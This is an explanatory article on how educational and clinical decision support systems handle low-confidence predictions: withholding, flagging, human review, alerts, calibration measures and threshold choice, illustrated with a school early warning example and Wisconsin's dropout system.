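# How decision support systems handle low-confidence predictions: withholding, flagging, human review and alerts to teachers

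## Low-confidence predictions and what a system can do with them

A decision support system is software that gives a person a prediction to act on. Schools use such systems to identify pupils who may fail a course or leave without graduating, and to score essays. Hospitals use them to pick out patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Some predictions are always less reliable than the rest, and the fallback is what the system and the people around it do with those cases. It can range from showing a warning sign beside a number to handing the whole case to a human.

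In American schools, tools that predict failure or dropout are called early warning systems. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) cites a federal survey in which 52% of respondents had such a system by the 2014–15 school year.

### One pupil's record

Yang (2024), in *DMP_AI*, describes a 2022 algorithm that used a weekly prediction model to raise alerts as early as possible, though its developers never built a working system around it. In an invented example, a school runs a tool that also makes weekly predictions, scoring 150 pupils for their risk of failing maths. One of them, Dana, changed schools three weeks ago.

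The tool starts with three weeks of data on Dana's attendance, homework and quiz marks, while most pupils have a full term of data. A model fitted to the records of earlier pupils, whose results the school already knows, turns the data into a score, which for Dana is a 55% chance of failing. Since that is more than half, the tool predicts that she will fail. It then attaches a confidence score, which is how likely the prediction is to be right. In the simplest design this is the same 55%, and it is meaningful only if the tool is well calibrated, meaning that about 55% of the predictions made at that level come true. Finally, the tool compares the confidence score with a threshold, below which it stops treating a prediction as fit for normal use. This school has set the threshold at 70%, and the predictions for Dana and 19 other pupils fall below it.

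For the remaining 130 pupils, the teacher opens a list on Monday and reads who is likely to fail. These pupils make up 87% of the year group, which is the tool's coverage. The error rate among them is its selective risk, so if 13 of the 130 predictions turn out wrong, the selective risk is 10%. The school now needs a fallback for Dana's record. If nobody designed one, the software may list her like everyone else or leave her out, and the teacher will not know that there was a choice.

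Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) shows how easily the uncertainty gets lost at this last step. It gave each pupil a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of graduating from high school on time, with a margin of error. According to the state Department of Public Instruction's help page, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the cut-off between high and low risk was 78.5. DEWS labelled a pupil "high risk" if the score plus the margin was below the cut-off, "low risk" if the score minus the margin was above it, and "moderate" if the cut-off fell within the margin. Perdomo and colleagues found that the margin was about 3 points for nearly everyone, so in practice "moderate" meant a score between roughly 75.5 and 81.5.

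Schools saw these labels as colours. Twice a year, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), they received a list of pupils with green, yellow or red beside each name. Yellow stood for a score too close to the cut-off to call. A teacher used to traffic lights would more naturally read it as "some risk". The two readings can come apart: when a new state exam entered the calculation in 2016–17 the margins grew, and more pupils turned yellow while fewer turned green or red. The pupils themselves need not have changed at all. (The state withdrew the dashboard data in October 2023 and said that it was evaluating the future of the system.)

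### Why a prediction comes out uncertain

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that can decline to predict, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two causes of low confidence. One is ambiguity. For example, a pupil's record may resemble those of earlier pupils, about half of whom failed, but the data don't include whatever separated the two halves, such as a sick parent or a good tutor. Adding thousands more records of the same kind would not help. Ambiguity also arises when the model is too simple for the pattern it is meant to fit.

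The other cause is novelty, meaning the case is unlike anything in the data the model learned from. Examples include a pupil who arrives from a country with a different marking scale and a pupil whose attendance is recorded as zero because somebody forgot to fill in the register.

The cause of low confidence affects which fallback is suitable. An ambiguous case stays ambiguous until someone adds new information. For a novel case, waiting a few weeks or correcting the register may be enough. Dana's case could be either, and her teacher cannot tell which from "55%" alone.

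### The four options

- Withholding means not showing the prediction, whether or not the user is told. Papers also call it abstention or selective prediction. DEWS left the score blank for a pupil with too little data from the previous year, and Wisconsin DPI warned schools that a blank did not mean "not at risk": they should find out why it was blank and judge the risk from current local data.
- Flagging means showing the prediction together with a sign that it is uncertain. Dana appears in the Monday list at 55%, with a note that the figure rests on three weeks of records.
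- Routing means sending the case to a human whose judgement becomes the result. Papers also call it deferral. An essay-scoring engine with nearly equal support for a 2 and a 3 passes the essay to a trained rater, and the rater's mark stands.
- An alert is a message that asks a particular person to look at a particular case. Dana's maths teacher gets a note on Monday asking whether Dana has already covered this term's material at her old school.

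An alert can accompany withholding, flagging or human review. Withholding often needs one, because only people who open the dashboard will see that a score is blank. In Wisconsin, logging on was voluntary, and Perdomo and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of districts used the dashboard regularly. In the remaining third, blank scores and red labels alike may well have had no effect.

Systems also combine these options, sometimes in ways a teacher would struggle to notice. Wisconsin's pupils did not sit the state exam after schools closed in March 2020, so the department first withheld preliminary scores statewide for the next school year. It then produced final scores by carrying forward exam results from a year earlier. The help page mentions the substitution in its data notes, which flags it only to people who read them.

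### Which option fits the decision

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) classifies predictions used in human decisions by whether a human must keep control of the final decision and whether that human is likely to know things the model does not. Together, these two distinctions give four situations, each with its own strategy.

| | A human need not make the final decision | A human must make the final decision |
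|---|---|---|
| The human knows nothing extra | Automate the decision | Help the human to judge and accept the model's advice |
| The human knows things the model does not | Divide the cases between model and human | Help the human to see when the model is likelier to be right and when they are |

Liu and colleagues drew the grid for predictions in general, but it also narrows the choice of fallback for uncertain ones.

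A practice app can choose the next exercise without a teacher's approval, and the teacher has no more data on the pupil's clicks than the app has. When the app's confidence in a prediction is low, it can withhold the prediction and set a standard exercise. The case for automating such decisions rests on a long line of studies, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which statistical predictions matched or beat those of human experts. Those results are averages over the kind of cases the models learned from. They are much weaker evidence about the few cases where a model's confidence is low, so they are a poor argument for letting the app act on every prediction.

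Flagging suits a head of department who must sign off every coursework mark and who reads the same essay as the scoring engine. Liu and colleagues recommend using models simple enough to follow, reporting the model's accuracy, providing practice on examples with known answers, and stating the uncertainty of each recommendation.

Routing is suited to cases where no rule requires a human decision but a human can see more than the model, such as short science answers with hand-drawn diagrams that the model cannot read. There are two ways to choose which answers go to the human. Rejection learning uses only the model's confidence and passes on any answer where it is low. Learning to defer trains the model and the sorting rule together, and takes into account how well the human is likely to do on each answer. Learning to defer can perform better because an answer that is too hard for the model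 may also be too hard for the marker, in which case sending it over takes time without improving the result.

Dana belongs in the bottom right of the grid. The school decides what help she gets, and her teacher may know things about her that aren't in any database. The system could either flag the prediction or withhold it, with an alert requesting that information from the teacher. A 55% chance is an estimate for pupils whose records look like Dana's, and it doesn't account for what her teacher knows. A teacher who treats it as final ignores the information that was the reason for putting the teacher in charge.

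The same score can fall in different parts of the grid depending on what it is used for. Nobody needs to approve a score that triggers a reminder email, but somebody does if the score helps to decide whether a pupil repeats the year. In *Closing the loop*, an article on the human role in educational AI, Ninaus and Sailer (2022) therefore argue for deciding case by case how much power to give a system, based on how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

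### Following too much and answering too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. For example, a teacher might read "will fail" beside Dana's name and move her to a lower set without opening her exercise book. Ninaus and Sailer cite evidence that people prefer an algorithm's judgement to another person's even when they cannot see how the algorithm works. This preference is not itself a mistake, but it makes it easier to follow a wrong prediction.

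Automation bias also weakens one of the better arguments for keeping a teacher involved. Ninaus and Sailer reason that a conclusion is more likely to be correct when teacher and system agree, and that a disagreement may reveal an error that would otherwise stay hidden. Both points depend on the teacher judging independently. If she saw the prediction first and went along with it, her agreement provides almost no further evidence that it is correct.

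People can also ignore a system's recommendations. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes and largely disregarded its recommendations. Designers therefore cannot assume that users will trust a prediction too much, or too little.

Alert fatigue is a more specific kind of neglect, in which people stop answering alerts that are often wrong. In the standard cautionary example, an outside evaluation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model found that it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Liu and colleagues take this as a source of alert fatigue, but the two figures do not measure how staff behaved.

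A fallback that reduces one of the two problems can worsen the other. Sending Dana's teachers a caution about every uncertain prediction might make them less trusting, but it would also add 20 messages a week, which they may be deleting unread by the end of term.

### Base rate, sensitivity and precision

Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be right. It depends on the quality of the model, but also heavily on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system catches, such as the share of pupils on course to fail who get an alert. The sepsis model's sensitivity was 33%.

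Suppose that a tool catches 80% of the pupils who would fail, and also raises an alert on 20% of those who would pass. In a year group of 1,000 with a base rate of 10%, 100 pupils are heading for failure. The tool catches 80 of them. It also raises 180 false alarms among the other 900. That makes 260 alerts, and the precision is 80 out of 260, or 31%. Move the same tool to a school where 20% fail, and it catches 160 pupils and raises 160 false alarms. Precision is now 50%, with no change to the model. In general, for sensitivity s, base rate b and false-alarm rate f,

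precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

When the outcome is rare, the second term in the denominator is large, and most alerts are wrong even from a decent tool.

Wisconsin's figures fit this pattern. About 90% of its pupils graduate on time, so about 10% do not. DEWS labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk, and Perdomo and colleagues report that slightly under 70% of them graduated on time anyway. The label's precision was therefore a little over 30%. This is about three times the 10% rate among all pupils, so the label was informative, but a counsellor using the list would still have found more than two wrong labels for every correct one.

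Some of those predictions may have looked wrong because the school stepped in and helped. Perdomo and colleagues tested for this by comparing pupils just on either side of the cut-off. They estimated that labelling a pupil high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12, so there may have been no effect. Even if the label raised that chance by 12 points for every pupil labelled high-risk, most of them would have graduated without it.

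A fallback changes both precision and sensitivity. If 60 of the 260 alerts in the earlier example have low confidence, and only 12 of those 60 are right, withholding them raises precision from 31% to 34%. It also cuts sensitivity from 80% to 68%, because the system no longer flags 12 pupils who were going to fail. Ninaus and Sailer give school examples of the two errors, in which a system judges a ready pupil unready for higher secondary education or predicts a pass for a pupil who then fails. The first error keeps a pupil out of higher secondary education and the second leaves a pupil without help, and there is no formula for weighing one against the other.

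### Where the idea came from

Work on machines that could decline to answer began with character recognition. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated the recognition of characters blurred by worn type and electrical noise as a decision under risk. One version of the problem put a weight on each consequence and minimised the expected loss. Another fixed the share of characters that the machine could reject and minimised the errors among the rest. Highleyman (1962) also allowed a recogniser to reject a pattern when its decision would be unreliable. An early survey of character readers from NIST, the US standards agency, included a table of economic break-even points against reject rates, presumably because a person had to deal with every rejected character.

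Chow's rule, the best possible rule for deciding when to reject a case, is to reject it when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. In 1970 Chow worked out how errors trade off against rejections in a system that follows this rule. His derivation assumed that the probabilities involved are completely known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they are usually unknown in real problems.

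Essay scoring later brought the same arrangement into schools. Engines scored the ordinary answers and sent unusual ones, such as those that were off topic or oddly structured, to human raters. The scoring system for Texas's state tests now divides the work this way on a very large scale.

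## What a confidence score measures and when it misleads

A single result cannot show whether a confidence score was accurate. If the tool gives Dana a 55% chance of failing and she fails, the right figure could have been 55% or 90%. To check the score, the school needs to take a group of predictions made at similar confidence and compare that confidence with the share that came true.

### Calibration error

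Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

P(the prediction is right | its confidence is p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A school can only estimate this, because few pupils share exactly the same score. The usual method is to sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

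ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

The sum runs over the bins, where n is the total number of predictions, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of predictions in bin m that were correct, and confₘ is the average confidence of all predictions in that bin.

Suppose that Dana's school waits for the year's results and sorts its 150 predictions this way:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Share right | Gap |
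|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 24 | 80% | 5 points |
| 80–90% | 50 | 85% | 45 | 90% | 5 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 93% | 48 | 96% | 3 points |

The weighted average is (20×10 + 30×5 + 50×5 + 50×3) / 150, or 5 points, written as an ECE of 0.05. This average obscures a gap twice as large in the row that contains Dana and the other pupils who need a fallback. Some papers therefore also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (0.10 here).

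The gaps are unreliable when bins are small. Even if each of the 20 predictions in the top row had a 60% chance of being right, 10 or fewer would be right about one time in four. From one year group, the school can't tell whether its tool is overconfident about pupils like Dana or the gap is due to chance.

### Calibrated scores that cannot sort

A confidence score can have a low ECE and still fail to identify the predictions most likely to be wrong. If 80% of pupils pass a course and a tool predicts a pass for everyone with 80% confidence, its ECE is zero, although it uses nothing from any pupil's record. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, on all the calibration measures known until then, predicting the base rate for everyone does at least as well as giving honest predictions.

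A tool that does use the records might make 60 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 at 65%, of which 26 are right. It would also be perfectly calibrated and right 80 times out of 100. But if the school withheld the 40 less confident predictions, only 6 errors would remain among the other 60. With the tool that always gives 80%, the school would have to choose which 40 to withhold at random, and about 12 errors would remain.

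The usual measure of sorting is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score that cannot sort has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The tool that uses the records has an AUC of about 0.69. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a comparison of 523 image classifiers, measures sorting and calibration separately.

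Calibration matters most when a person reads the confidence score. If software compares the score with a threshold, how well the score separates correct predictions from incorrect ones matters most. For example, a grading system such as CHiL(L)Grader, which passes uncertain answers to human markers, could multiply its scores and its threshold by 0.9 and still pass on the same answers.

### Two pupils at 50%

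Even a score that does well on both measures can hide how much information about the pupil it is based on, which matters to a teacher. Pupil A has a year of records, with good homework, weak tests and patchy attendance. About half of the earlier pupils with similar records failed, so the tool gives A a 50% risk of failing. Pupil B arrived last week. The tool fills B's empty fields with course averages, and because about half of pupils on the course fail, B's risk also comes out at 50%.

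Pupil A needs a conversation. Another month of the same kind of data probably won't change the estimate, but ten minutes with A might reveal an evening job or a plan to drop the subject. Pupil B needs more data, such as marks from the old school or a short diagnostic test. B's estimate may change a lot with that data, so a serious talk about failing would be premature.

Pupil A's record is ambiguous. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) calls such uncertainty aleatoric if no improvement to the model can remove it, and epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge, such as too little training data. The uncertainty about Pupil B is usually called epistemic, since more data would reduce it, but the label fits awkwardly because the missing data are B's own marks, which a better model could not supply. It is more useful for a school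 to ask what would reduce the uncertainty than what to call it.

B's empty fields produce a middling score, which a threshold can catch, but a record unlike the training data may produce a very confident one. If a pupil's old school marked out of 20 and the tool reads a good mark of 14 as 14%, it may predict failure with 97% confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as inputs moved away from the training data. A low ECE on last year's pupils is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on this year's if the two groups differ. Catching records unlike the training data takes a separate check on the input, which the COMPOSER sepsis model makes with a method called conformal prediction.

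### Class probabilities and temperature scaling

The confidence score that takes the least computation is the model's own output. A neural network calculates a raw number, called a logit, for each possible result, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The confidence score is the probability of the most likely result. If the only possible results are "pass" and "fail", and the logit for "fail" is 2 higher than the logit for "pass", the probability of failing is 0.88.

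In the networks that Guo and colleagues tested, these probabilities were usually too high. The ECE was typically between 4% and 10%, and one 110-layer image classifier reached 16.5%. They attribute this to training, which keeps pushing the probabilities up after the network already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. The higher probabilities fit the training examples but overstate the network's accuracy on new ones.

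Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every logit by one number, T. Developers choose T using cases with known results that they kept out of training. With T = 2, the difference of 2 becomes 1, and the probability of failing drops from 0.88 to 0.73. For the 110-layer classifier, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Temperature scaling does not change which result is most likely, so the model makes the same mistakes as before. When there are only two possible results, it does not change the order of the confidence scores either, so ranking predictions by confidence works no better. It also does not separate pupils A and B, because a probability of 50% means that the two logits are equal, and they stay equal whatever T is.

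### Repeated sampling

One way to separate A from B is to run the model many times with small random changes and see how much the answers vary. The common version, Monte Carlo dropout, uses a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. Developers normally stop doing this after training, but here they continue, run the same record through the network perhaps 100 times, and measure how widely the results spread.

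Suppose that every run gives pupil A a risk of 50%, while half of the runs give B 10% and the other half give B 90%. Both averages are 50%, but the standard deviation is 0 for A and 40 points for B. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a result is, splits each pupil's uncertainty in two:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the runs + disagreement between runs

A 50% risk has an entropy of 1 bit, and a risk of 10% or 90% has about 0.47 bits. In this simplified example, the predictions for both A and B average 50%, so the total entropy is 1 bit in each case. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from that total gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A's predictions are all 50%, so the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. B's are split evenly between 10% and 90%, so it is about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

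Hu and Rangwala (2019), in *Reliable Deep Grade Prediction with Uncertainty Estimation*, predicted students' grades in their next courses at a large public university. They used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a model many times with different units randomly switched off and measures the spread of its predictions. The average error rose as the spread grew. They suggested that advisers act only on confident predictions, and noted that a stricter threshold would cover fewer students.

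*Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent test in knowledge tracing, which uses a pupil's past answers to predict whether the next one will be correct. The study trained three existing types of model on answers from about 12,000 pupils on Eedi, an online maths platform, tested them on another 1,493 pupils, and ran each prediction 100 times. The models were right about 72% of the time. Setting aside the 20% of predictions that varied most across those runs raised accuracy among the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points.

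The predictions set aside were wrong 1.45 to 1.6 times as often as the others. Given the overall accuracy, this implies that roughly six in ten were still right. A teacher who took over all these cases would spend most of their time on predictions that did not need correcting.

Mitton and colleagues also compared the spread with a simpler signal from item response theory, a standard statistical model of test answers based on the pupil's ability and the question's properties. Using the spread to choose which 20% of predictions to set aside improved the AUC, here a measure of how well the model separates correct from incorrect answers, about five times as much as using the simpler signal. They did not compare the spread with the network's own probability after temperature scaling, which takes one run instead of 100, so it is unclear how much the repeated runs add.

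They also tested whether known facts about the pupil and the question could explain the spread. Question difficulty, pupil ability and earlier practice on the topic explained at most 23% of the epistemic part. They attribute the rest to what the network has learned from each pupil's sequence of answers. Some of it could equally be due to chance in training, since they used only one random seed.

The study is less informative about pupil B, because it included only pupils with at least 100 answers and used the last 100 from each. The start of each sequence still resembles a new pupil's record, because the models could not use earlier answers. In two of the models, the spread shrank as answers accumulated, as one would hope. In the third, DKT, it grew over the first 20 questions and then levelled off, so predictions for a pupil with almost no record could appear less uncertain than those for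 a pupil with 20 answers. Mitton and colleagues also warn that the entropy formula does not always separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly, and they did not rely on it to choose which predictions to set aside.

None of this has been tested in a classroom trial. One proposed fallback, an easier diagnostic question, would suit pupil B well because it collects the missing data without taking up a teacher's time.

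### Confident errors about students

A threshold does not catch wrong predictions made with high confidence. Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, call these cases "unknown unknowns". In their invented example, a model is trained mostly on students with a strong maths background, among whom those who spend little time on the course videos tend to pass. A weaker student also spends little time on the videos, because he is struggling. The model predicts with high confidence that he will pass, so nobody steps in, and he fails. Repeated sampling would probably not expose this error, because every run would lack the same information about his background.

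They looked for such errors in six courses at a European university. Three were open online courses with 2,400 to 18,700 students each. The other three were "flipped" courses with 147 to 292 students, who prepared online before class. Two types of model used records of clicks, videos and quizzes to predict who would fail. They counted a prediction as confident if the predicted probability of failing was at most 25% or at least 75%.

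Confident errors appeared in both kinds of course and were more common in the flipped ones, where the models had no data on what happened in class. The two types of model were about equally accurate overall but made different mistakes. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, more often gave an uncertain score, while the neural network produced more confident errors than uncertain predictions. A school that compared the two on accuracy alone would miss this difference, which matters because uncertain predictions can trigger a fallback and confident errors don't. In the course with 15,394 students, even a 2% rate is more than 300 people.

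Galici and colleagues then tried to explain which students received confident errors, and found some suggestive patterns. In the flipped courses, for instance, students who used the video controls often were more likely to receive one, perhaps because frequent use can be a sign of either careful study or confusion. But overall, the students' recorded behaviour explained little, and the researchers concluded that training another model to detect these cases was not a promising solution.

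The researchers emailed a questionnaire to 1,721 people who had recently published at education technology conferences, and 112 completed it. Respondents first saw a mock-up with plain pass or fail predictions, and about three-quarters said they would not trust it in their classroom. They then read about an added feature that would mark and explain possible confident errors. With this feature, 82% said they would feel more assisted, and 79% rejected the statement that they would trust the predictions less. Most still said they would not rely on the model as much as on a colleague.

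These answers are weak evidence about teaching. Few of those invited took part, a fifth of those who did had never taught or tutored a course, and none of them made a decision about a student. The feature was also hypothetical, and the study's attempt to explain confident errors suggests it would be hard to build.

In later work on knowledge tracing, Mitton and colleagues found that their models tended to predict failure on hard questions with very high confidence. They recommend investigating this before anyone uses the method where such a prediction could harm a pupil. The weakest quarter of pupils also had the smallest share of predictions set aside, 16–17% compared with up to 23% in other groups. Mitton and colleagues consider this fair because weak pupils were not simply being referred to teachers. However, the lower share also means that a confident but mistaken prediction about a weak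 pupil is less likely to reach someone who could correct it.

### Asking a language model how sure it is

With language models, another method is to ask for a confidence score along with the answer. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared this with two alternatives in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, using seven models and three sets of students' answers in chemistry, general science and electronics. Each model had to decide whether an answer met a given point in the marking scheme.

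For self-report, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. For self-consistency, they ran the same question five times and used the share of runs that gave the majority answer. For token probability, they used the probability the model assigned to "yes" or "no" in its verdict.

Self-report was the best calibrated method, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for self-consistency and 0.235 for token probability. It also needed only one run, while self-consistency needed five. But an ECE of 0.166 is still large, since it means that confidence and accuracy differed by nearly 17 percentage points on average. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.100. All seven models are open-weight and date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

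Both methods were weak at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. For self-report, the average AUC was between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on the dataset and the size of the models. With the larger models, token probability had slightly higher AUCs than self-report on the chemistry and general science answers, even though its calibration was much worse. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on whether a teacher will read the score or the system will only compare it with a threshold.

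Cong and colleagues found the opposite order for self-report and self-consistency, using one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and 4,562 of the general science answers. The ECE was 0.029 for self-consistency, 0.051 for self-report and 0.096 for token probability.

The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used raw scores, whereas Cong and colleagues first recalibrated theirs using human marks for a tenth of the answers. In the first study, a score estimates the chance that the model's verdict is right. Cong and colleagues converted it into the chance that the student's answer is correct, so a confident verdict of "wrong" has a score near 0 and uncertain cases fall in the middle. The results for raw self-reported scores are more relevant to a school with no marked answers. A school that can mark a few hundred should recalibrate first and then compare the methods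 on its own students' answers.

Even after recalibration, self-consistency differed from actual accuracy by 28 points in its worst bin. Cong and colleagues then combined all three scores with answer length and a measure of ambiguity. They measured ambiguity by grouping answers with similar meanings and checking whether human markers had given the answers in each group the same mark. The combined score had an ECE of 0.044, slightly higher than self-consistency alone, but it was better at separating correct marks from incorrect ones. Setting aside the least confident 40% of answers raised accuracy from 70% on all answers to about 90% on the rest.

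The new measure may treat some answers as ambiguous when they aren't, because the grouping ignored which question each answer belonged to. For example, "It gets hotter" could be right for one question and wrong for another, so the group would look ambiguous even though neither answer was hard to mark.

Raw scores from language models are also hard to use with a threshold because they cluster near the top of the scale. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that 86% of the self-report and token probability scores in their study were above 0.8 and fewer than 1% were below 0.2, a pattern they call a "confidence floor". Hardly any scores would fall below even a threshold as high as 0.5. They advise basing the threshold on the scores that a particular model and method produce.

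Moving the threshold helps less with self-consistency. All five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases, so those cases share one score and no threshold can separate them. A threshold can therefore send at most about 11% of verdicts to a human, unless it sends all of them. Since the models were wrong in more than 20% of cases, at least about half of the errors must have occurred when all five runs agreed.

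Self-reported confidence allows finer thresholds, but few verdicts meet a strict one. If a school accepted errors in no more than 10% of automated verdicts, the larger models could judge on average 31% of the general science answers, 17% of the electronics answers and 4% of the chemistry answers.

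## Choosing the threshold below which a system holds back

Dana's school set its threshold at 70% confidence, but it could have chosen 60% or 90%. A higher threshold gives teachers more cases to check and lets fewer of the tool's mistakes through. The oldest way to choose the number is to compare the harm a mistake does with the work a check takes.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a system marks exam answers, and a human can review any mark before pupils see it. Let E be the loss from a wrong mark, R the loss from a review, and p the chance that the system's mark is wrong. If the system is well calibrated, p is 1 minus its confidence.

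Suppose the system's mark has probability p of being wrong, and a wrong mark costs the exam board E. Accepting the mark has an expected cost of p × E, while sending the answer to a reviewer who never makes mistakes costs R. Review is therefore cheaper when p × E > R, or p > R / E.

Real reviewers do make mistakes. If they get a share h of the marks wrong, referring an answer costs R + h × E, because the board pays for the review and still risks a wrong mark. Review is now cheaper when

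p × E > R + h × E

and dividing both sides by E gives

p > R / E + h.

If a wrong mark costs as much as ten reviews, R / E is 0.1. With perfect reviewers, the board should refer every answer with more than a 10% chance of error, which means confidence below 90%. If reviewers err 4% of the time, the limit rises to 14%, which means confidence below 86%. For an answer marked with 88% confidence, accepting the mark has an expected cost of 1.2 reviews. Sending it to a perfect reviewer costs 1, and sending it to one who errs 4% of the time costs 1.4.

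The version without h is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Later work added the reviewer's mistakes to the formula. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), for example, uses a penalty with the same two parts, a fixed amount for consulting the expert and a further amount if the expert is wrong.

The threshold depends only on how bad a mistake is relative to a review, but even that can be hard to estimate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that the two may be measured in different units. A review takes minutes of a teacher's time, while a wrong mark may keep a pupil off a course. One way round this is to start with a threshold and work out the ratio it implies. If reviewers never err, a 70% threshold makes sense only if a mistake is about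 3.3 times as bad as a review. The staff at Dana's school may find it easier to say whether that sounds right than to come up with a ratio themselves.

The rule also needs reliable probabilities, though mainly near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. Errors in estimates closer to the threshold lead to wrong decisions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For instance, a scoring engine that is overconfident only when it awards a 4 might need a higher threshold for 4s than for 2s.

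### When a missed pupil costs more than a false alarm

This calculation gives every wrong mark the same loss, but a system that alerts teachers can make two kinds of error. Suppose the loss is 10 for missing a pupil who then fails, 2 for alerting a teacher about a pupil who would have passed, and 1 for asking a human to check the record. Assume for now that the check is always right and that correct decisions add no loss. For a pupil whose risk of failing is r, the expected loss is 10 × r with no alert, 2 × (1 − r) with an alert, and 1 with a check.

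| Risk of failing | No alert | Alert | Check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | No alert |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1 | Check |
| 40% | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1 | Check |
| 55% | 5.5 | 0.9 | 1 | Alert |

If r is the probability that a pupil is at risk, staying silent has an expected loss of 10 × r and sending an alert has an expected loss of 2 × (1 − r). A human check has a loss of 1, so it is better than silence when r is above 10% and better than an alert when r is below 50%. The school should therefore have a person check pupils whose risk is between 10% and 50%.

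This band is not centred on 50% because one mistake is worse than the other. Without the option of a check, the school would start sending alerts at a risk of 17%, where silence and an alert both have an expected loss of about 1.7. The decision is hardest there, so a check reduces the expected loss the most. A risk of 50% would be the hardest case only if both mistakes were equally bad. If both had a loss of 10, the band would run from 10% to 90%.

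A single confidence threshold does not account for this difference. At Dana's school, the 70% threshold treats every risk between 30% and 70% as uncertain. Dana's risk is 55%, so the system sends her record for a check, even though an immediate alert would have a lower expected cost. A classmate with a 20% risk counts as a confident "pass", so nobody looks at the record, even though a check would halve the expected cost.

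Mistakes by the person checking narrow the band. If teachers miss 10% of the pupils who would fail and wrongly expect 10% of the others to fail, the band shrinks to between 13% and 29%. The upper end moves much further than the lower end because a false alarm carries a penalty of only 2. Preventing one therefore saves little, and an imperfect check soon stops being worthwhile.

Two studies of AI marking tried a one-sided rule, in which the AI can award marks but a human must confirm low ones. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), accepting only full-credit marks gave almost perfect agreement with human marking, but covered less than a third of the exam parts. *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) found that a fairly loose limit on estimated risk accepted 81% of marks.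 A stricter limit, combined with a rule against accepting answers the AI had marked as wrong, left about 70% for manual marking. Because both settings changed together, it is unclear how much of the extra work came from the stricter limit. A one-sided rule does little to stop the AI from being too generous, so it suits an exam where wrongly withholding marks is worse than wrongly awarding them.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

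Once a school has past predictions with known results, it can see how each threshold would have performed. It sorts the predictions by confidence, accepts them one by one starting with the most confident, and plots the selective risk against the coverage to get a risk-coverage curve. If the confidence score is useful, the curve starts low and rises as less confident predictions are included.

Gautam and Katuwal Chhetri, in *When Should Educational AI Stay Silent?*, calculated one from the records of 32,593 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict who would fail or withdraw, and tested it on a fifth of the students. The table converts their thresholds into confidence. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the error rate among only the students that each lower threshold adds.

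| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate among students added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26.3% | 1.3% | – |
| 90% | 35.7% | 3.6% | 10% |
| 80% | 52.7% | 7.3% | 15% |
| 70% | 69.3% | 10.7% | 21% |
| 60% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 34% |
| 50% (everyone) | 100% | 19.9% | 47% |

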